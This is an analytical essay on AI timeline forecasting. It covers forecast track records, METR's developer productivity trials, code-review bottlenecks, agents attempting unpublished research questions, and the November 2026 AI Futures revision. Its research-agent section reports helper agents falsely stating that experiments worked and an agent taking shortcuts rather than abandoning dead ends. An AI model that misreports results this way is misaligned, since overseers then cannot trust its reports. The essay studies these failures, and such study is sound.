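Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea that human-level AI is always predicted to be a fixed number of years away in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s, and over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Their data have serious limits, because the predictions came from public statements, and someone who expects AI soon has more reason to publish a date than someone who expects it in 200 years. Armstrong and Sotala also had to use their judgement to turn vague remarks into single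 years.

In 2016 AI Impacts found a mistake in the paper's other well-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column as showing who was an expert, and they accepted the correction. The mistake concerned who made the predictions, so it doesn't undermine the finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years from when they were made.

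More recent forecasters haven't kept predicting the same number of years. The median date for machines doing every task was 45 years away in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 18 years away in December 2024. Researchers have clearly changed their estimates in response to something, even if the original 45 years was little more than a number that sounded right.

### What a good short-range record shows

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Because AI won the Olympiad medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.955, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.835, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. Had AI failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the 50% forecast still 0.25. A single question is therefore weak evidence of skill,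 since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to 43 different events should expect about one of them to happen.

Adding more AI questions helps less than it seems. If the four results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. But one unexpected improvement in AI could have caused them all, and in that case the chance could be as high as 2.3%. When n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

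n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors on twenty questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten also think forecasters may have made one large error about the years from 2022 to 2026, and that progress could fall back towards expectations. Others think AI is an exception to the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly. Reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that more computation keeps making AI better, normally produces worse forecasts, but it may have produced better ones for AI.

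The record in other fields also supports a modest view of individual forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individually they didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Alexander reports that Metaculus forecasts on 56 AI questions beat Laplace's rule of succession, but the margin was only about 70% as large as on all 1,373 questions in the comparison.

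Forecasters with good short-range records don't agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. This doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much.

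Long-range forecasting skill is hard to test directly. Astral Codex Ten reports only one known study of 25-year forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments whose short-range questions bear on the long-range dispute as a possible way round this. For AGI, organisers would need questions about nearer events whose outcomes people with early and late AGI forecasts predict differently. One such question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

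Benchmark forecasts may not be useful for judging forecasts of AGI, because someone can predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as people with later dates. Someone like Ege Erdil can expect high scores soon and AGI decades later, because he puts less weight on the scores as a sign that AGI is close.

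Until transformative AI arrives, we can score only the forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. It will be decades before anyone can show that a forecast of 2060 was too early. A list of scored AGI forecasts would therefore make people who expect AGI look too optimistic even if it were due next year.

### Whether automatic checks explain the difference

Many of the results that arrived early were on tasks where a program can check an answer immediately. Naam argues that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut work because researchers mostly build tests that a machine can mark. Companies can also train models on such tasks. If automatic checking explained the whole difference between early and late results, forecasters could expect fast progress on tasks that can be checked this way and delays on others.

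| Event | Can a program check success? | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on FrontierMath | Yes | Early |
| Hard programming problems | Yes | Early |
| Beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds | Yes | Late |
| A good high-school history essay | No | Early by the 2022 survey |
| Driverless taxis | Not fully | Late |

An automatic check helps AI reach a milestone early, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Of the milestones that researchers in 2016 were 90% sure AI would reach by 2023, Angry Birds was the only one it missed, even though the game keeps score automatically. No program reliably marks history essays, yet AI could write them sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, too, people marked the written proofs.

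Forecasters were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen, even though it is also easy to measure. Mathematics differs from hydrogen in that failed attempts are quick, harmless and inexpensive. A model can try a problem thousands of times in a day, while a hydrogen company has to build a plant to learn what it costs to run, and a driverless car that makes a mistake may kill someone. These are only a few cases, and it is easier to find a pattern in them once the results are known.

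Benchmarks also define success in advance. FrontierMath has a fixed list of problems, so the unseen work U in the introduction's formula can still include a method nobody has found, but not a new requirement. Driverless cars had both kinds of unseen work, and dealing with fire crews was one of the new requirements.

Economic change also has no such fixed list. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct but asks where the growth and job losses are. AGI would have to do both well-defined work, such as proving theorems, and work such as running a laboratory, where one attempt can take months and new requirements appear along the way. A forecaster who uses progress on the first kind of work to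 predict progress on the second assumes that AI will either learn to do without quick, inexpensive failures or find a way to make them possible.

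## Trials of AI in real work

Trials in ordinary work can test that assumption, because people there choose tasks they need done and someone has to use the result. These trials can also move a problem from U, the unseen work, to L, the listed work. A forecaster may not suspect a problem until a trial exposes it. Once researchers name it and measure how often it occurs, later trials can check whether newer AI systems still have it.

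### Developers who were slower with AI

METR ran a randomised trial with the AI tools of February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

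The trial measured:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI, after adjustment for how hard they expected each task to be (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The forecasters had some reason for optimism, since the best systems of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on their own.

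Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and surveys, and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to keep using it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from its help. The projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also made little use of the unwritten knowledge that people gain from years on a project. Sixteen developers are too few to confirm any single cause.

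Unreliability was already a well-known problem, but missing context is harder to notice from benchmarks because a benchmark task usually includes everything needed to solve it.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Its code passed the human authors' tests in 38% of attempts, roughly as expected from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting faults.

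METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair an AI submission, compared with about 78 minutes for the original developers to do the task themselves. By those figures, AI should have saved time in the trial. Either the repair estimates were too low, which is possible because METR calls them very rough, or developers lost a lot of time instructing the AI and checking its work.

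METR (2026) made a larger comparison in March, with 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed the solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, though the projects had adopted all of them, so METR measured the AI systems against that rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem.

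Newer systems had reduced this obstacle. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. METR doesn't regard the remaining gap as a limit on what AI can do, because each system had only one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to be rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappears when METR counts only the systems that were the best at their release. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest system in the comparison, so these results provide little evidence about the AI of late 2026.

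### A repeat trial that many developers avoided

METR (2026) reported in February on a second randomised trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and covering over 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a speed-up, but the best estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speed-up in the second.

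METR thinks the true gain was larger, because developers kept the tasks that AI helped with most out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a single task that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of 49%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4%.

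An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save substantial time. Developers could evidently tell to some extent where AI would help, so it probably would have saved more time on the tasks they withheld. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to give up AI. In addition, developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

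In a later survey, which METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, yet the first trial, run around that time, had measured a slowdown. Both results can be true because the survey had different participants, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

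The slowdown of early 2025 has therefore probably reversed, as METR believes, though nobody knows by how much. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is also evidence of a reversal.

### More code than people can review

When AI speeds up coding, the delay can move to the next step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been accepted into the shared code.

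The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

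The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less. The effect of adopting AI was 44% in codebases started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. The older codebases also used older technology, which might explain the difference, but one would expect the same pattern if AI still lacked the unwritten context that held it back in METR's first trial.

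Review became the new obstacle. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. If those shares and the growth figure cover the same months, roughly nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review.

AI has taken over part of this work, and automated reviews now cover about 84% of the company's pull requests, up from 19%. It is less clear whether they catch what people would have caught. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure doesn't capture faults that take months to appear.

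Public projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many pull requests. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without explicit review.

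More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. If coding is a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding k times faster and changes nothing else, then:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

With k at 2.8 and an overall speed of 1.3, s is about 36%. At that share, even instant coding would make the whole project only 1.56 times as fast as it was without AI. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of the range, but it shows why a forecaster can't use a measured gain in coding as the pace r for a whole project. To raise r much further, AI would also have to speed up the other steps, including review.

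### Agents given unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on work with no fixed measure of success. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of computing for the model itself and more for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

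The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research itself. But both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

For one question, the agent had to find a way to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. It tried six approaches on small or artificial examples and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. AI reviewers it consulted pointed out many of the faults that the human grader later found, but the agent added caveats instead of starting again with a new approach.

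Kirgis and colleagues name five kinds of failure: poor judgment of what makes research good enough, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and neglect of instructions as the project went on. Before the experiment, they asked twelve of their co-authors what would go wrong. Eleven answered most of the questions.

| Expected failure | Co-authors who expected it | What happened |
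|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Occurred in both projects |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't fix | 9 of 11 | Agents fixed every technical fault but one |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Both papers exceeded the page limit |
| Selective reporting of good results | 7 of 11 | Kirgis and colleagues found none |
| False reports that an experiment had worked | 4 of 11 | Helper agents misstated results five times, and the main agent caught each one |

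The co-authors were right about the shortcuts, but most also expected an engineering problem that AI had largely overcome. A forecaster who relied on their list would have included too much engineering work in L. The list could also have left out failures that nobody had thought to ask about.

Newer or different systems might do better. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the same failures appeared. It did find real data where Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial examples. But it used up its budget in just over two days and had little left for writing, while Opus 4.8 had left more than half of the same budget unspent. The team couldn't fairly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research.

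Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the team's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Those biases could have affected a close decision, but the AI reviewers that the agents used to assess their own work never recommended acceptance either. The result is stronger evidence about what agents couldn't do in mid-2026 than about how long the problem will last.

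### Counting new kinds of failure

A series of trials could do more than add problems to a list, because the rate at which new kinds of failure appear is evidence about how many remain. Suppose researchers record every failure and sort the failures into kinds. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised an estimate for problems of this sort:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures recorded

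Kinds seen only once matter because researchers came close to missing them. If many kinds have turned up just once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. The statistician Anne Chao's related formula, originally for counting species, gives a rough minimum for those:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Record | Failures | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Minimum unseen kinds |
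|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 200 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 10 |
| After two years, few new kinds | 400 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1% | 2 |
| After two years, many new kinds | 400 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 4% | 16 |

In the middle row, researchers have probably found most of the problems that this type of work can expose, so a forecaster can lower U. In the last row, they know of 13 more kinds of problem than a year earlier, but the estimate of what they haven't seen has also grown.

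Both formulas assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. In real trials, new kinds of failure seem to become rare within one type of work and common again when the work changes, though a handful of studies can't establish that. METR's 2025 review of AI-written code used five categories of fault, and its 2026 comparison, also of open-source code, added only one, damage to other parts of the program. However, METR had chosen the categories in advance, so it could have missed a new kind of fault. When Kirgis and colleagues moved from coding to research, they found five kinds of failure that weren't on METR's list. When a second AI system worked on the same research question, little was new except a different way of mismanaging a budget.

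Untested settings limit what a forecaster can conclude. An AI that transforms the economy would have to run projects for months, work with people who disagree and deal with physical equipment. The six-day research trial tested none of this. A low count of new failures can also mean that agents stopped before reaching the harder problems.

Trials that follow systems as they improve could help estimate q, the months of new work that each month of known work uncovers. If fixing ten known failures exposes one new failure of similar size, q is about 0.1, close to what Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. If it exposes five, q is about 0.5.

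None of these studies keeps such a record. Those that sort failures each use different categories, and He and colleagues measured output and review without listing the AI's mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent, independent evaluation of AI on real tasks, and note that METR, Epoch AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States already do some of this. Tracking success rates wouldn't be enough to estimate U, because a rate can rise while new kinds of failure keep appearing. Researchers would have to apply one set of categories to every trial and record when each kind of failure first occurred. They could begin with the logs and expert reviews that Kirgis and colleagues have published.

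## The November 2026 revision by the AI 2027 authors

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply, mainly because METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They roughly define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The new evidence is about r, the pace of work. The group had already revised its dates three times in the previous year.

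### From December 2025 to August 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced its gaps model with the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project later explained that the forecasters used METR's time horizons to set how much effective computation an automated coder would need, then simulated progress towards that level. The model's headline dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo explained his own later dates by writing that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

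The two forecasters' own medians then moved steadily earlier.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for the April change. METR's enlarged task set and its results for newer models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon starts at 70 minutes and doubles at a constant rate, the first change brings the date forward by about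 18 months and the second by about 6. Growth can accelerate in the actual model, which makes both effects smaller.

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder required, though Lifland had put it at 125 years. The group now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the amount above 1, counting doublings as they had for time horizons.

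Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months. That amount must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

His starting value was a compromise between very different measurements. He took 1.04, the low end of METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027. The staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months when corrected for one unusually strong model. He chose 5 months partly because he trusted colleagues who thought growth was slower.

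Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all led him to nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed, though they had tried not to look at the results before choosing.

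Both Lifland and Brendan Halstead, a co-author, adjusted the model's output to allow for unknown problems. Lifland was glad he had done this in 2025, but he made a smaller adjustment in August because the new model had been tested more. Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step from an automated coder to AI that outdoes top experts take at least six months. The group had recently found that it had left out one such factor, the time it takes to retrain a model after someone invents a better algorithm.

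### Grading the scenario

The group also compares events with *AI 2027*. In its first grading, it estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, another measure of real use, had since exceeded the prediction.

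In November the group estimated that the measure that had been lagging was now five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have surged in a few months, but part of the change could come from error in one of the estimates. The group had already lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

The year 2027 in the title was never a consensus median. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. If the November forecast is right, these forecasters were revising in the wrong direction each time they adopted a later date in between.

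### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, they received figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's analyses and forecasts, and they interviewed staff. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

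The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025 the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

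The speed-up ratio depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recounts that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its Opus 5.5 report and about 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 report, and that METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. He grants that, with only the public models, someone could still argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Much of the evidence for a trend rather than a single jump comes from these unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can test.

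The estimated speedup also depends on where the old trend ends. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried two starting points for the new trend, using Anthropic's data from the spring. Starting at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86, but starting one model later, at Opus 4.6, the factor is 4.28. Epoch AI limits the freedom to choose a break in its own tests by comparing several shapes of curve and using a statistical criterion to determine whether the data justify a break at all. METR adds that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been 20% higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

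METR gave little weight to the most dramatic productivity figures. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR was also cautious because an early look at people's public output, from its May survey of technical workers, suggested that the highest claims were exaggerated.

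### What Anthropic supplied and what it removed

Anthropic produced the benchmark scores, the training data and the polls, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

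METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though it accepts free use of their models. It can do this kind of study only if a company gives it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors and now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and far better evidence.

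Anthropic's other measures of AI-led research have the same limitation. The company rates its research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and no area had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

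If the odds of AL4 work multiply by the same factor over the next six months, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. Two readings are too few to establish that trend. Even if it held, people would still be setting the tasks and checking the results, and the change from AL4 to AL5 could be much harder than the change that produced the 26%.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the increase in code had raised research output. Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. In one common formula, output grows as the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work, so if that share is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice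 the output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new code were padding, the same formula would give 1.6 times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### From a twofold speed-up to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures, a twofold acceleration with 80% of it due to AI, imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. AI's factor is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 if the 80% applies to the extra speed, and 2^0.8, or about 1.74, if it applies to the logarithm of the acceleration. The published 1.7 fits the logarithm better, though starting from the measured 1.9 gives about 1.7 either way.

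The logarithm makes more sense when causes multiply each other's effects. AI then makes progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast, which multiply to 2. This table applies the same rule to METR's range and to different shares for AI.

| Total acceleration | 50% due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
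| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3.00 |

At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be about what Greenblatt had expected for the year, which Zvi gives as 1.15 to 1.3. At the high end, AI would already be making research more than twice as fast.

Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If AI accelerates only the half of progress that comes from algorithms, as in the original *AI 2027* forecast, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to speed up 1.7-fold. In the scenario, AI sped up algorithmic progress only 1.5-fold in early 2026. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so the gain in labour would have to be more than 2.4-fold.

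### Six ways of reaching a date

The post uses the group's full model and several simple extrapolations. One extrapolation concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
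| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if AI can improve itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

These results are less independent than they look. At least two of the simple methods use figures that Anthropic or its staff reported, and the last starts from METR's reading of Anthropic's data. A bias in what Anthropic measures could therefore move several dates in the same direction. Only the method based on self-reports gives a date after 2027, although the post warns that those reports may be too optimistic. The post also gives reasons an exponential might be too cautious.

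The filtered model gives the earliest date and needs the most careful interpretation. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Filtering discards the simulated runs that don't match that speed-up, which leaves mostly runs in which AI research was already advancing rapidly. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

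METR's range is too wide to treat 1.7 as a known fact. Suppose the chance of such a speed-up was 4% beforehand, and that METR's finding is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The chance then rises to 29%, and it reaches 50% only if the finding is 24 times as likely. The forecasters can answer that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, and they list possible faults in it. They also rely on other evidence and on methods that need no such filter. But if the model was wrong, its filtered February date shouldn't be given much weight either, since the filter keeps the rest of the model.

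Their combined forecast is more cautious than their February one. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

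Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers much of the revision a late response to what the companies had been saying for months. He also points out that a small change in how quickly growth accelerates can change the date dramatically.

### Whether AI will solve the unseen problems

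In the introduction's formula, doubling r halves the time for listed and unseen work alike. That is the optimistic case for AI solving problems nobody has noticed yet. But AI may speed up the two kinds of work by different amounts:

time left = L / r₁ + U / r₂

Here r₁ is the pace on listed problems and r₂ is the pace on unseen ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that L is two years and U is three years at the historical pace.

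| Pace on unseen problems (r₂) | Listed work at double pace | Listed work at four times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 years | 3.5 years |
| Doubled | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Quadrupled | 1.75 years | 1.25 years |

If AI speeds up only the listed work, doubling the pace of that work again saves just six months. Most of the remaining time then depends on how fast people or AI find ideas.

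METR's estimate is some evidence about r₂. Anthropic's researchers presumably ran into unforeseen problems during the year, and the company still made about two years' worth of progress. So unexpected problems of the kind that hold back benchmark scores didn't prevent the acceleration. The estimate is much weaker evidence about problems that don't affect those scores, and METR is less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader, less well-defined tasks.

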